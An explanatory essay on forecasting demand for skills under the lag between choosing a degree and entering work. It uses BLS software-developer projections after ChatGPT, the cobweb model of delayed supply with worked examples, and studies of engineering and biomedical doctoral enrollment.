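# Forecasting skill demand for students who choose a field years before AI changes the work

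## The years between choosing a field and working in it

Skill-demand forecasting is the attempt to estimate, some years ahead, what kinds of work employers will pay for and how much they will pay. Students and universities rely on such estimates, even if they never read one, because education takes time. A student who picks a field this year will start working in it several years from now, and a university that opens a program this year will wait even longer for its first graduates. The time between choosing a field and starting work in it is the training lag. The lag does little harm when demand for an occupation changes slowly, but when demand changes a lot within that time, people finish training for jobs that are no longer available, or employers can't find graduates with the skills they need.

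AI has made this old problem more pressing. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes prose and code on request. Students who had just enrolled in accounting, law or programming could soon watch software do some of their coursework. How this affects their degrees depends on how the work changes by the time they graduate, which anyone choosing a field has to guess.

### How long the lag lasts

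A US bachelor's degree nominally takes four years. Among people who earned their first one in 2015–16, only 44 percent had finished within 48 months of first enrolling, and the median was 52 months, according to *How long does it take students at colleges and universities to complete...* from the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a federal agency. The median was 45 months for those who graduated at 23 or younger and 162 months, or thirteen and a half years, for those who graduated at 30 or older. These figures exclude students who never finished.

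A US law degree takes three years of full-time study after the bachelor's. Graduates then take the bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, usually in July, and wait until the fall for the result. An eighteen-year-old who sets out to become a lawyer therefore needs seven years or more, while a college senior who decides on law school at 22 needs about half that. Registered nurses can qualify sooner, through either a two-year associate degree or a four-year bachelor's degree, followed by a national licensing exam. Two years is optimistic, though. *Time to Degree* (Shapiro, Dundar and colleagues, 2016) found that people who completed an associate degree in 2014–15, in any field, had been enrolled for an average of 3.3 years.

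The doctorate has the longest lag by far. In the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*, the 2024 median is 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral program, 7.3 years from the start of graduate school and 8.6 years from the bachelor's degree. The median time from the bachelor's degree is 8.2 years in computer and information sciences and 15.6 years in education. The typical person who received a doctorate in 2024 finished college around 2015, about seven years before ChatGPT was released.

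Universities also take years to create new degrees. A new degree normally needs approval from faculty committees and the governing board, often from a state agency if the university is public, and in fields such as nursing from a professional accreditor. Academic hiring runs on a yearly cycle, so a department that gets funding for a new post one fall rarely has someone teaching before the next. If approval takes one year and hiring another, the first students arrive two years after the decision to create the degree, and the first four-year graduates reach employers six years after it.

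Universities can expand an existing program faster than they can start a new one, and they do so in response to demand. The most direct evidence in the literature review of the Federal Reserve's *Educational Exposure to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) comes from Conzelmann and colleagues (2023). They found that when demand for a field rises, universities award more bachelor's degrees in it, teach more credits and hire more non-tenure-track faculty, who have no path to a permanent post. The response was stronger at institutions that do not award doctorates. Hiring non-tenure-track faculty lets a department grow without committing to decades of salaries for a trend that may not last.

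### Four meanings of "skill demand"

A forecast that a skill will be "in demand" may refer to any of four quantities, and an accurate forecast of one can be a poor guide to another.

The number of jobs is the one that headlines usually report: how many people will work in an occupation in some future year.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the main US occupational projections, defines openings in *Occupational openings and separations* as net new jobs plus separations, meaning workers who leave the occupation for another one or leave the labor force. Most openings come from separations. For 2016–26, BLS expected 4.7 percent of workers to leave the labor force each year and another 6.4 percent to switch occupations. An occupation can therefore shrink for decades and still recruit every year. But an experienced worker from another occupation may fill a vacancy instead of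 a new graduate, and BLS doesn't project the supply of workers, so the number of openings doesn't show how many people will compete for each one.

Pay depends on both demand and how many people can do the work. The value of a particular skill within a job can collapse even if the job title remains in use and the occupation does well.

Employment and pay in an occupation can move in opposite directions. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compared two US clerical occupations that computers transformed between 1980 and 2018. The number of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. The paper attributes the difference to which tasks computers took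 over. For bookkeepers, these were mostly the simpler ones, such as recording transactions. The problem-solving that remained required training, so fewer people could do the job and those who could earned more. For inventory clerks, computers took over the harder tasks and left counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do. Autor and Thompson allow that bookkeeping jobs may also have disappeared because firms had all the bookkeeping they needed once each clerk could do more of it.

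Meanwhile employers kept hiring bookkeepers. Bookkeeping lost about 13,000 jobs in an average year, but at the separation rates BLS projected for the whole economy, about 11 percent a year, an occupation of 1.1 million people needs some 120,000 replacements annually. A forecaster in 1980 who correctly predicted that a third of the jobs would go, and advised students to stay away for that reason, would have steered them away from rising pay and regular vacancies. The forecaster would still have been right to tell them not to build a career on entering figures in a ledger. Taxi driving shows the opposite pattern. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson describes how satellite navigation made a driver's knowledge of local streets nearly worthless, after which wages fell and the number of drivers rose.

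### From degree to occupation

Forecasters project occupations, but students choose degrees, and the two match only loosely. In the Federal Reserve analysis, which uses a national survey of college graduates from 2013 to 2021, 30 percent of political science majors worked in management and 35 percent in legal or office jobs. The match is closer in technical fields, where at least 67 percent of those with degrees in mathematics and computer science, engineering, or accounting worked in computing and mathematical, engineering, or management occupations.

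Turning an occupational forecast into a forecast for a degree therefore takes a weighted average. If a share s₁ of a degree's graduates enter an occupation that will grow by g₁ percent, a share s₂ enter one that will grow by g₂ percent, and so on for every occupation they enter, then expected growth for the degree is s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …. The weights matter as much as the growth rates. *Occupational projections overview, 2021–31* (DeZarn, Ilic-Godfrey and Krutsch, 2023) gives BLS projections for that decade of 7.6 percent growth in management, 9.6 percent growth in legal occupations and a 4.5 percent decline in office and administrative support. With these same rates, average growth for the political science graduates in management, legal and office jobs would be 8.7 percent if the whole 35 percent did legal work, and 1.1 percent if the whole 35 percent did office work.

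Researchers who study AI and college majors score each major by averaging the AI exposure of the occupations its graduates enter (the degree to which AI could do or assist each occupation's tasks), weighted by the share of graduates in each. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) bases these weights on the occupations that recent graduates held soon after finishing. This is sensible, since a survey of all graduates would include people who became managers later in their careers. But the weights still describe earlier cohorts. If an occupation stops hiring beginners, the next cohort will enter a different mix of occupations, and a forecaster who uses the old shares will miss the change.

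Occupations also draw on more than one degree. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, employers typically want a bachelor's degree, but they take people who studied engineering or mathematics as well as computing, so computer science graduates compete with all of them. Licensed work is the exception. Only people with the right training may take the nursing exam, and most of them become nurses, so a forecast for nursing jobs is close to a forecast for the nursing degree.

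### A student who started in fall 2022

A student who entered a four-year computer science program in the United States in fall 2022 and graduated on time in spring 2026 took about 45 months to finish, the median for young graduates.

The official outlook for software developers was excellent when this student arrived on campus. On September 8, 2022, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) released its projections for 2021–31, in which software developers had the third-largest expected increase in jobs of any occupation. DeZarn and colleagues report that BLS expected developer jobs to grow by 26.0 percent, from 1,425,900 to 1,796,500, and total employment to grow by 5.3 percent. Median pay in 2021 was $120,730 for developers and $45,760 for all workers. In the technical note to *Employment Projections* (2022), however, the agency wrote that the figures are "not intended to be a forecast of what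 the future will be". They describe what BLS expects under stated assumptions, including full employment. The agency also listed high school and college students first among the people who use the projections to find out which jobs are in demand.

ChatGPT came out less than three months later. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics explained the projections in November 2022, it said computer workers would be needed to develop and deploy products including AI tools, and it expected AI-based virtual assistants to displace customer service representatives. Its reasoning left out the possibility that AI would take over part of the developers' own work. By 2024, when the student was about halfway through the degree, nearly half of workers in computer and mathematical occupations were using generative AI on the job, according to a survey by Bick and colleagues that the Federal Reserve cites.

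Later editions of the projections have become steadily more modest. The middle row comes from a July summary by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), and the last row comes from the August 2026 update of its page on software developers.

| Decade projected | Developers in the first year | Projected rise | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–31 | 1,425,900 | 370,600 | 26.0% |
| 2024–34 | about 1,690,000 | 267,700 | 15.8% |
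| 2025–35 | 1,717,800 | 174,700 | 10% |

The 2022 projection has done well on the number of jobs. By 2025 the occupation had added 291,900 jobs in four years, nearly four-fifths of the rise projected for ten. Under the newest projection, it would pass the level once expected for 2031 about a year early. Median pay for developers also rose about 13 percent between 2021 and 2025, slightly more than the median for all workers.

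A student entering the job market in a particular year needs to know when growth will happen, but a ten-year projection gives only the total. BLS projected that employment in all computer and mathematical occupations would grow 15.4 percent over the decade, and 4.6 points of that growth had already happened by August 2022, before the student's first lecture. Developer employment grew by roughly 90,000 a year from 2021 to 2024, while the student was in school, and BLS now expects growth of about 17,500 a year.

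BLS expects 106,100 openings a year for developers and testers together in 2025–35, but fewer than one in five will come from new jobs. The projections do not separate junior posts from senior ones, so we cannot tell from them how many openings will go to people with no experience. In 2022 the student also could not know how many others were choosing the same major, or what an employer would pay in 2026 for the ability to write routine code.

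### Who has to forecast

Students need to know whether a job will be open to them in the year they finish, and at what pay. There is half a century of evidence on whether they try to forecast this or follow the pay they see when they choose. The answer largely determines whether a field swings between glut and shortage.

Universities decide which programs to open, enlarge or close for graduates who may start work six years later, and the buildings and permanent staff they commit to will remain for much longer. These decisions should be judged by whether they anticipated future demand rather than responded to demand that already existed.

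Students and universities rely on estimates from official and expert forecasters. Past estimates can be checked for how close they came and whether they did better than simply assuming that every occupation keeps its present share of all jobs. In the technical note to its *Employment Projections* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will progress at about its historical pace, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if progress is much faster.

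## The cobweb model of delayed supply

When many students choose a field for its current pay, they can cause that pay to fall. They graduate at about the same time, and employers who no longer have to compete for them offer less. The lower pay discourages the next group of students, so a few years later employers run short again. Economists call this the cobweb model. It requires only a training lag and students with backward-looking expectations, who assume that current pay will last until they graduate, so the cycle can occur without new technology or bad luck.

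### From potatoes to graduates

Economists first developed the model for farming, where growers decide what to plant months before they know the price they will get. According to Poitras (2023), in *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations*, three economists published versions of it in 1930, apparently independently: Umberto Ricci in Italy, Jan Tinbergen in the Netherlands and Henry Schultz in the United States. Ricci was correcting Henry Moore, an American who had estimated supply and demand for potatoes and assumed the market would return to balance. But in Moore's estimates, which measured prices and quantities against their trends, a one-unit rise in price cut purchases by 0.702 units and raised the next harvest by 0.801, so each swing would be about 14 percent larger than the one before. Nicholas Kaldor named the model in 1934 for the path of prices on a supply-and-demand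 diagram, which looks like a cobweb.

Ezekiel's *The Cobweb Theorem* (1938) combined these versions. According to Poitras, Ezekiel's theorem applies only when producers plan as if the present price will last and their own output won't affect it, output takes at least one full period to change, and the price then depends on the supply available. Degrees fit these conditions fairly well, with some of the same exceptions Ezekiel noted. Students can switch majors or drop out, much as farmers can plow a crop under.

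The American economist Richard Freeman applied the model to engineers, physicists and lawyers in the 1970s. It may also fit veterinarians, because they train for at least six years. *Human Capital Investments Among Veterinarians* (Smith, Seaman and Adamov, 2021) compares the number of first-year veterinary students with the number of new bachelor's graduates. The ratio rose from 0.20 percent in 1950 to 0.32 percent in 1955, then fell to 0.17 percent by 1970 and recovered to 0.24 percent by 1980. Starting salaries, adjusted for inflation, fell from 1978 to 1986, after several large entering classes. That looks like a glut, but a drop in demand would also lower salaries, so Smith and colleagues used the value of pet food shipments as a separate measure of demand.

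### The two equations

Let w(t) be the starting pay, in thousands of dollars, of the cohort that graduates in period t, and let N(t) be the size of that cohort, in thousands. One period is one training lag.

w(t) = a − b·N(t)

N(t) = c + d·w(t−1)

In the first equation, which describes employers, a is the strength of demand and b is how far pay falls, in thousands of dollars, for each extra thousand graduates. In the second, which describes students, c is the number who would choose the field whatever it paid, and d is how many thousand more choose it for each extra thousand dollars of pay. Students' expectations are backward-looking, so they respond to w(t−1), the pay of the cohort graduating when they choose.

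Putting the second equation into the first gives w(t) = a − bc − bd·w(t−1). Pay stops moving when w(t) equals w(t−1), which happens at

w* = (a − bc) / (1 + bd).

Subtracting this balance from both sides leaves

w(t) − w* = −bd·(w(t−1) − w*).

The minus sign means that pay above the balance for one cohort is followed by pay below it for the next. The swings die out when the product b·d is below 1, repeat forever when it is exactly 1, and grow when it is above 1.

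Suppose pay is $1,000 too high. That attracts d thousand extra students, and each extra thousand lowers pay by b thousand dollars, so the next cohort's pay is b·d thousand dollars too low. The swings shrink if b·d is less than 1, which means students respond to a change in pay less strongly than employers do. For example, if a $1,000 raise attracts 800 more students, and employers hire 1,000 more graduates for each $1,000 drop in pay, the next cohort's pay is $800 too low. Swings that grow cannot last long because, as Norman Buchanan pointed out in 1939, producers in such a market would lose more than they earned.

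Suppose a = 120, b = 1, c = 12 and d = 0.8. Pay balances at (120 − 12)/1.8 = 60, or $60,000, and 60,000 people graduate in each period. If demand then rises and a becomes 138, the new balance is $70,000, with 68,000 graduates. The market can't reach that balance yet because the people who could fill the extra jobs haven't trained. Employers compete for the same 60,000 graduates, and pay jumps to $78,000.

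When students see pay of $78,000, many enter the field. The field then has 12 + 0.8 × 78 = 74.4 thousand graduates when they finish, and pay falls to 138 − 74.4 = 63.6 thousand dollars. Fewer students enter at that pay, so the next cohort has only 62.9 thousand graduates and pay rises to $75,100. Pay then falls to $65,900 and rises to $73,300. Each gap between pay and the $70,000 balance is four-fifths of the previous one. With a four-year lag, pay would take forty years to come within $1,000 of the balance and stay there.

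The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) describes the same sequence for engineers, starting with the rise in demand from NASA's creation in 1958. Employers complain of a shortage for about four years, until the students who responded to the high pay graduate. People then start to talk of a glut.

### When demand moves during training

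Forward-looking students would do much better in this example. If they know that demand has risen and that others will respond to it, they expect pay of 70, and 68,000 of them enroll. Pay reaches 70 as soon as the first cohort to choose after the change graduates. The cohort already in training still gets a windfall, with pay of 78.

Suppose instead that students chose the field for its current pay of 78, and that demand falls back to a = 120 while they train. There are still 74.4 thousand of them when they finish, so their pay is 120 − 74.4 = 45.6. That is $14,400 below the new balance pay of 60 and $32,400 below the salary that attracted them.

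Forward-looking students who took the higher demand to be permanent would also have lost out, though by less. With 68,000 graduates, pay would have been $52,000. The fall in demand after students had chosen therefore accounts for $8,000 of the $14,400 shortfall, and the overcrowding caused by the earlier pay of $78,000 accounts for the other $6,400. Students can avoid the overcrowding by working out how many others will make the same choice, but they would have had to know years ahead that demand would fall to avoid the rest.

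### How people form expectations

Between copying the latest salary and working out the balance there is a middle way, which Marc Nerlove brought into the cobweb model in 1958. Under adaptive expectations, people revise their last forecast by a fraction g of the amount by which it missed. If e(t) is the pay that students expect when they choose, then

e(t) = e(t−1) + g·[w(t−1) − e(t−1)].

With g = 1, this is the same as backward-looking expectations. With g = 0.5, students who expected 60 and then see 78 raise their expectation halfway, to 69. This makes the market more stable, because the swings die out whenever b·d is below 2/g − 1, which is 3 when g = 0.5 but only 1 when g = 1.

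| Training lags after demand rises | Backward-looking | Adaptive (g = 0.5) | Forward-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| 1 | 63.6 | 70.8 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 75.1 | 70.1 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 65.9 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 4 | 73.3 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

Nerlove tested the idea on American crop data from 1909 to 1932. Poitras reports that the estimates implied stable markets for cotton and corn but an unstable one for wheat, which Nerlove found hard to believe.

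Critics objected that people who use a fixed rule keep making errors they could easily notice. Muth (1961), in *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, proposed that people's expectations are, on average, the same as the predictions of the relevant economic theory. These forward-looking expectations, called rational, can still be wrong, but not in a way anyone could have predicted from what was known at the time.

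Suppose that when pay is 78, an economist who knows the cobweb model publishes a forecast that the next cohort will earn 63.6. If students believe it, only 62.9 thousand enroll and pay turns out to be 75.1. The forecast is self-defeating because students act on it. The rational expectation is 70, the only forecast that comes true when everyone believes it.

Muth's main argument was that if a theory could reliably forecast better than the firms in a market, someone could profit from it by speculating, running a firm or selling the forecasts, until the advantage disappeared. This is less convincing for degrees than for pigs, because nobody can buy up engineers during a glut and sell them in the next shortage. A student who sees a glut coming can only choose something else, and one student's choice barely changes the size of the cohort.

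The evidence Muth collected from farming and business counted against the simple cobweb. If producers always expected the last price, their forecasts and the actual prices would tend to move in opposite directions, but surveys found that they moved together. Prices in a cobweb also peak every two production periods, and Ronald Coase and Ronald Fowler had noticed in 1935 that hog cycles were longer. Random shocks alone can produce regular-looking cycles too. For graduates, a cobweb with a four-year lag should bring a peak in pay about every eight years, so ups and downs at other intervals are weak evidence for one.

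### Cobweb markets in the laboratory

Economists can't easily tell from market data what people expected, so they have built small cobweb markets in the laboratory. For *Learning in Cobweb Experiments* (2003), Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues recruited 108 people, mostly undergraduates, and put them in groups of six. In each of 50 rounds, participants predicted the next price of an unnamed product and earned more for closer predictions. They saw past prices but not the equations behind them, and they didn't know that their own forecasts determined the price.

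The researchers ran three versions, in which the equivalent of b·d was 0.87, 1.96 and 7.75. If everyone had repeated the last price, the first market would have settled and the other two would have swung forever. In all three, the average price came close to the balance, but the variance differed. The random noise that the researchers added accounted for a variance of 0.25. Over the last 25 rounds, the variance was 0.29 to 0.32 in the stable market, 0.26 to 0.60 in the unstable one and 0.66 to 3.32 in the most unstable.

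The participants therefore did better than the backward-looking rule but, in the unstable markets, worse than rational expectations. The remaining swings were irregular, with almost no pattern that a clever participant could have used.

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004) compared two kinds of market, using 78 participants in 13 groups. In one, as with crops, a high expected price increased supply and so lowered the actual price. Prices there quickly settled at equilibrium. In the other, modeled on speculation in assets, a high expected price led people to buy, which raised the price further, and prices did not settle quickly. Degree choices resemble the crop market, because expectations of high pay draw more students into a field, which lowers the pay. Bao, Hommes and colleagues (2012), in *Individual expectations, limited rationality and aggregate outcomes*, then shifted the equilibrium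 by large amounts without warning, and prices in the crop-like markets quickly settled at the new level.

These results are encouraging, but students face harder conditions than the participants did. Participants saw the exact price after every round and could correct themselves 49 times. Students choose a field once or twice, and 25 rounds at four years each would take a century. Later students can learn from earlier cohorts, but only if someone records how those cohorts fared and the market hasn't changed much since.

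### What dampens the swings

In the two equations, each cohort sells its skills for one period and then leaves the market. Real graduates stay for decades, and a new cohort is small compared with the number of people already doing the work. Ezekiel saw the same limitation in farming, where one period's output of a long-lived product only adds to a much larger stock.

Suppose that in the worked example pay instead depends on the whole workforce, 15 percent of which leaves during each training lag, and that students are still backward-looking. A steady 60,000 graduates per period then supports a workforce of 400,000, and pay is a − 0.15 times the workforce in thousands. When demand rises to a = 138, pay still jumps to 78 and 74.4 thousand students still respond. But the workforce grows only from 400,000 to 414,400, so those students earn 75.8 when they graduate, only slightly less than they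 expected. Pay then falls to 74.3 and 73.1 over the next two periods and gradually approaches 70 without overshooting.

But if demand falls back to 120 during training, that person earns $57,800. Nearly all of the $20,200 shortfall from $78,000 now comes from the fall in demand. A large workforce therefore protects students from the wage effects of each other's choices, but not from a change in what employers want.

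The protection is also weaker for beginners. If employers hire new graduates for junior jobs that experienced workers don't compete for, starting pay depends mostly on the size of the new cohort, and the original equations are more accurate. Smith and colleagues therefore consider the entry-level market the best place to test the model.

Pay also swings less when people can change occupation. *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?*, an article by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, summarizes George Borjas's labor economics textbook as explaining that where barriers to entry are low, a small rise in pay is enough to bring in workers from other jobs. In the equations, if each extra $1,000 in pay attracts m thousand people who are already qualified, b shrinks to b/(1 + bm). With b = 1 and m = 1, b halves, and b·d in the example drops from 0.8 to 0.4.

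Migrants can fill gaps in the same way. The National Academy of Engineering says that since the United States expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, the number of engineers has been able to change within a year. This should make cycles faster and changes in pay smaller. It only works while employers can get the visas, and it helps employers in a shortage more than it helps graduates in a glut.

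Storage also stabilizes farm markets. Muth showed that when traders hold stocks from one period to the next, a shock spreads over several periods and prices vary less. The nearest equivalent for graduates is to stay at university for another degree, but that costs money, and their existing skills may lose value while they wait.

### Passing shocks and lasting ones

How a student should interpret a fall in pay depends on whether the cause will last. In the original example, pay is 60. If demand then falls to a = 102, pay drops to 42.

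If the fall in demand is temporary, as in a recession, the students who avoid the field raise pay for those who enter it. Only 45.6 thousand graduate in the next cohort, and because demand has returned to 120, they earn 74.4. If demand stays at 102, equilibrium pay is 50, so the current pay of 42 still makes the field look worse than it is. A student who thinks the two cases are equally likely, and that other students think so too, should expect pay of 55.

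In Muth's analysis, the right forecast depends on how long shocks last. If all shocks are temporary, students should ignore current pay and expect the long-run balance. If all shocks are permanent, they should revise their forecast by 1/(1 + bd) of the surprise. Here that fraction is 0.56, which lowers the forecast from 60 to 50. If some shocks are temporary and others permanent, the right weight on the surprise is between zero and that fraction. Muth derived this for shocks to supply, but the arithmetic is the same for demand. Muth's example of a permanent shock was technological change that departs from its trend.

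A steady fall in demand is worse, because shocks are then more likely to be bad than good. Suppose a falls by 9 in every training lag as software takes over more of the work. Pay goes from 60 to 51, 49.2, 41.6 and 38.7. The drops are uneven at first, but every cohort earns less than the pay it saw when choosing, and the gap settles at about $5,000. AI could have this effect in some fields if it keeps improving at their main tasks. In fields where AI keeps adding to demand, current pay is always too low as a forecast.

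Advice that works for cycles can harm students when pay is in a long decline. 80,000 Hours suggests averaging a profession's past pay, adjusted for inflation, to better estimate future earnings. That would help a student in a cobweb or a recession. In the slide, the average of 60, 51 and 49.2 is 53.4, but the next cohort earns 41.6, so the latest figure alone would have been a better forecast. Students can't tell from pay alone which situation they are in, because a recession and a long decline both begin with a fall. To distinguish them early, students need some knowledge of why employers are paying less.

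## Engineering: whether students look at current pay or future demand

Engineering is a good field for testing the cobweb model. A bachelor's degree is enough to enter the profession, unlike in physics or chemistry, and the records of students and starting pay go back further than in almost any other field. Economists who studied this market still disagree about how students choose. Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, explained enrollment by pay at the time students enrolled. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that students look ahead to some extent. A good forecast could prevent the gluts that students create by following current pay, but it would help less if students look ahead, because they already use much of what a forecaster could tell them.

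### Freeman's engineers

Freeman used US figures for 1948 to 1972. Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, a master's thesis that estimated the model again, sets out two equations:

E(t) = α₁·S(t) − α₂·A(t) + α₃·E(t−1)

S(t) = −γ₀·G(t) + γ₁·R(t) + γ₂·D(t)

E(t) is the number of first-year engineering students in year t, S(t) is the starting pay of engineers with a bachelor's degree, and A(t) is pay in other professions. G(t) is the size of the latest graduating class, R(t) is national spending on research and development (R&D), and D(t) is the output of durable goods.

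In the first equation, more students enroll when engineers start on higher pay, and fewer when other professions pay well. The last term makes the response gradual, because a large intake one year tends to be followed by another. In the second equation, employers pay new engineers more when research and industrial output grow, and less when a large class graduates. The equations produce a cobweb, but there is no glut if demand grows fast enough each year to absorb the extra graduates.

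Students respond strongly but slowly to pay. Freeman (1982), in *Elasticities of Demand for Educated Labor*, reviewed studies of engineering, law, physics and other fields. As a rough rule, a 1 percent rise in a field's pay raised its supply of students by less than 1 percent in the short run, but by 3 to 4 percent if the higher pay lasted. The gap comes from the gradual term. If α₃ is 0.75, the long-run response is 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 times the first-year response. Freeman also concluded that the swings in engineering die out, so only a big shock would make supply badly overshoot.

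### A forecast made in 1988

Syverson got almost the same results as Freeman for 1948–72. R&D spending alone accounted for 94 percent of the variation in engineers' starting pay, but two series that both rise for most of a period will correlate closely whether or not one affects the other. An earlier version of the model, for 1948–67, was harder to reproduce, probably because the early data were poor.

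Extending the data to 1986 gave this forecasting equation, in logarithms:

ln E(t) = 17.16 − 0.26 ln G(t−1) + 0.35 ln R(t) + 0.26 ln D(t) − 1.21 ln A(t) + 0.90 ln E(t−1) − 0.43 ln E(t−2)

Each coefficient is a percentage response, so a 1 percent rise in pay for other young graduates lowers first-year engineering enrollment by 1.21 percent in the same year. If 61 percent of entrants graduate, as Syverson assumed, and outside conditions stay constant, the equation produces an enrollment peak every ten or eleven years, each only about two-fifths as far above normal as the one before. The real peaks came in 1957, 1965 and 1982, at intervals of 8 and 17 years, so changes in research budgets probably affected their timing at least as much as the cobweb did. Federal R&D spending grew quickly in the 1950s, fell back from the mid-1960s, and grew again later, mostly for defense.

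The equation fit the past well. An earlier version, estimated on data up to 1984, was within 200 students of the 1985 figure and about 3 percent too low for 1986. Syverson then forecast enrollment to 2000. The actual counts come from Science & Engineering Indicators' *Undergraduate enrollment in engineering and engineering technology programs* (2004), which continues the same series.

| Year | Baseline forecast | Actual first-year students | Error |
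|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 97,532 | 98,009 | −0.5% |
| 1990 | 109,452 | 94,346 | +16.0% |
| 1992 | 114,164 | 93,427 | +22.2% |
| 1994 | 107,825 | 85,047 | +26.8% |
| 1996 | 100,600 | 85,375 | +17.8% |
| 1998 | 100,284 | 94,909 | +5.7% |
| 2000 | 105,366 | 101,773 | +3.5% |

The forecast showed enrollment climbing 23 percent between 1987 and 1992, as small graduating classes improved the job market. Instead, enrollment fell slightly and then fell further. Over the fourteen years, the forecast's average error was about 12,300 students. Assuming that enrollment would stay at its 1986 level would have given an average error of about 7,000.

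Wrong assumptions explain some of the forecast's error. The baseline assumed that R&D spending and durable goods output would grow 2 percent a year, and that other young graduates' pay would grow 1 percent a year after inflation. But even with no growth in R&D or durable goods, the forecast for 1994 would have been about 92,000, well above the actual figure. Another version, which assumed that other young graduates' pay would grow 2.5 percent a year, was within 3 percent of the actual figure every year from 1989 to 1994 but 27 percent too low by 2000.

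The number of young people may also have mattered. Syverson left it out because adding total freshman enrollment hardly improved the fit, and because engineering enrollment had fallen in the early 1970s while the number of 18-year-olds was still rising. That number was then expected to shrink until the mid-1990s, when engineering enrollment reached its low. The timing could be a coincidence, but the number of young people may have had more effect in this period than in the earlier one.

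The equation also assumes that a given amount of work takes a roughly constant number of engineers. Syverson warned that if a technological breakthrough changed that number sharply, researchers would have to estimate the coefficients again. AI could be such a breakthrough, and researchers would need some years of data to estimate the new coefficients.

### Students who think about the competition

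In Ryoo and Rosen's model, students consider a whole career and not just this year's starting pay. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, which reports on a workshop where the two economists presented an early version, describes four equations. In a simplified linear form, with t now counting years, they are:

w(t) = a(t) − b·L(t)

L(t) = (1 − δ)·L(t−1) + N(t)

V(t) = the sum, as expected in year t, of w(t+4) + β·w(t+5) + β²·w(t+6) + …

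N(t+4) = c + d·V(t) − h·x(t) + k·N(t+3)

Engineers' pay, w(t), depends on the number of working engineers, L(t), and on the strength of demand, a(t), which shifts with research spending and other factors. Each year a fraction δ of engineers leave and N(t) new graduates join. V(t) is what a student choosing in year t expects to earn as an engineer, with later years counting for less because β is below 1. The number who graduate four years later depends on V(t), the size of the class one year ahead, and prospects in other professions, x(t).

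Students who look at future demand consider how many other engineers they will compete with. If engineering schools are already full, pay will probably fall when those students graduate, so fewer freshmen enter even though pay is still high. If everyone expects research spending to increase, more freshmen enter before pay rises.

To see which kind of expectation fit best, Ryoo and Rosen tested whether students go by current pay alone, past pay, future pay, or a mix of past and future pay. For future pay, they used what engineers actually earned later. According to the National Academies, they concluded that students look ahead, which makes the supply of engineers less volatile than in a simple cobweb model. They also found that supply responds strongly to changes in demand, while demand responds much less to R&D spending as a share of GDP. In the published paper, they claim only that students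 use "some forward-looking elements" and that the model fits reasonably well, so many students could still be going by current salaries alone.

The market still has ups and downs even when students look ahead and make no systematic mistakes. *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions* (Majumdar and Shimmotsu, 2006) estimated a similar model for Canadian scientists and engineers. After a permanent rise in research spending, the market took about two to eight years, on top of the four years of training, to get within 80 percent of its new balance. After a one-time rise, the number of science graduates went up and then stayed below normal for a long time, because the extra graduates were still in the workforce.

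### Why following current pay can be sensible

Enrollment can rise and fall with current pay even if students look ahead, because current pay helps predict future pay. Suppose engineers normally start at $60,000, but a surge in demand has raised this to $78,000. If the increase shrinks by 5 percent a year, 81 percent of it is left after four years. A backward-looking student expects to earn $78,000 on graduating, and a forward-looking one expects about $74,700, before allowing for how many others will enter the field. Both find engineering more attractive than usual, so enrollment that follows pay doesn't prove that students are short-sighted.

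Forward-looking students become less likely to choose engineering while a large class is still in school, whereas backward-looking students do so after it has graduated and starting pay has dropped. The 1988 equation may reflect forward-looking behavior. Its coefficient of −0.43 means that fewer freshmen choose engineering when the intake two years earlier was large, as Ryoo and Rosen's students would. But a series that moves in waves often produces a negative coefficient of this kind, even if freshmen don't consider the number of juniors.

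German data point the other way. University engineering programs there enrolled 15,000 new students in 1975, more than 25,000 in 1990 and well under 20,000 in 1998. Neugart (2000), in *The supply of new engineers in Germany*, tried to explain these swings with backward-looking and forward-looking expectations, and only the backward-looking model gave statistically significant results. Work on US, Swedish and Dutch data had come to similar conclusions. Adding the previous two years' enrollment improved the fit, which Neugart thought might reflect fashion or herd behavior. If so, some students follow each other rather than current or expected pay.

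The German result is still weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody recorded what pay students expected. The test relies on the researcher's estimate of expected pay, and if that estimate is poor, the forward-looking model will do badly even if students do look ahead.

### Doctoral students and the NIH budget

Doctoral training takes longer, so foresight matters more. Between fiscal years 1998 and 2004, Congress roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of medical research, from $13.7 billion to $28.1 billion. Biomedical scientists' pay and employment rose, as did enrollment in doctoral programs. Many of these students finished their PhDs just as funding stagnated. From 2006 on, universities generally produced more biomedical PhDs each year than the growth in related jobs could absorb, and new graduates' starting pay fell relative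 to other occupations.

Blume-Kohout and Clack (2013), in *Are Graduate Students Rational?*, tested whether biomedical doctoral students respond to current pay or forecast future conditions. A 1 percent rise in biomedical scientists' relative pay was associated with about 3.4 percent more new doctoral students in the same year. Blume-Kohout and Clack interpreted this as support for the cobweb model, in which students choose fields based on current pay, arguing that students with rational expectations would ignore it. That test is too strict, because a student who expects part of a pay rise to last should respond to it. The pay data also cover only 1999 to 2010, a period with one boom and one slump.

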